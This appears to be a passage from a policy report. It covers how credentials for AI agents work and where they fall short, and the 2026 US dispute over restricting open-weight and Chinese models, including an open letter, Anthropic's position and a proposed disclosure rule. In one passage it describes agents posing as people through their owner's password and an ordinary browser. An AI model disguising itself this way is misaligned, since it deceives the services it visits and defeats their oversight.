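However, the credential shows who is responsible for the agent, not which model it uses. Any program with access to the private key could sign the request, including a model with its safeguards removed. Attestation could connect the credential to a particular model, but most home computers can't provide it. This may not matter much to a bank, which mainly needs to know whose money the agent is spending and whom to hold responsible.

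Credentials have no effect on purely offline use. A model can write a threatening letter or explain how to make a poison without authorization from any service. Credentials also provide no protection on websites that don't require them, or against an attacker who breaks in through a security flaw instead of logging in.

A harder problem is that an agent can pretend to be a person by using its owner's password and an ordinary web browser. A website that asked only declared agents for credentials would mostly inconvenience the honest ones. To catch the others, it might have to ask every visitor for credentials, which would make it difficult to use the site anonymously. Credentials are therefore most promising for services that already have to know their customers, such as banks, and least promising for open websites.

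### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July started a public argument about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. Officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. According to Sharma, the administration was considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a license before exporting controlled goods to it.

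On July 24, about 270 companies and other organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data and give defenders abilities comparable to those of attackers. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace, but say prohibition is the wrong response.

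Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that didn't sign. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use such models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

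The letter and Anthropic's post both oppose a general ban and accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants tests to settle the question. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's argument as it applies to cybersecurity, but it is only one case and is not evidence about biology.

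Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, servers or software that people use to run open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Another argument concerns dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to spend about $5 billion to replace. Opponents of a ban argue, as Brookings does, that it would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop its own safer open-weight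 models.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen.

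A disclosure rule would work without a connection to the model, because the company does the reporting. But it would reveal only what companies know and are willing to admit. The House committees found that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, since developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.
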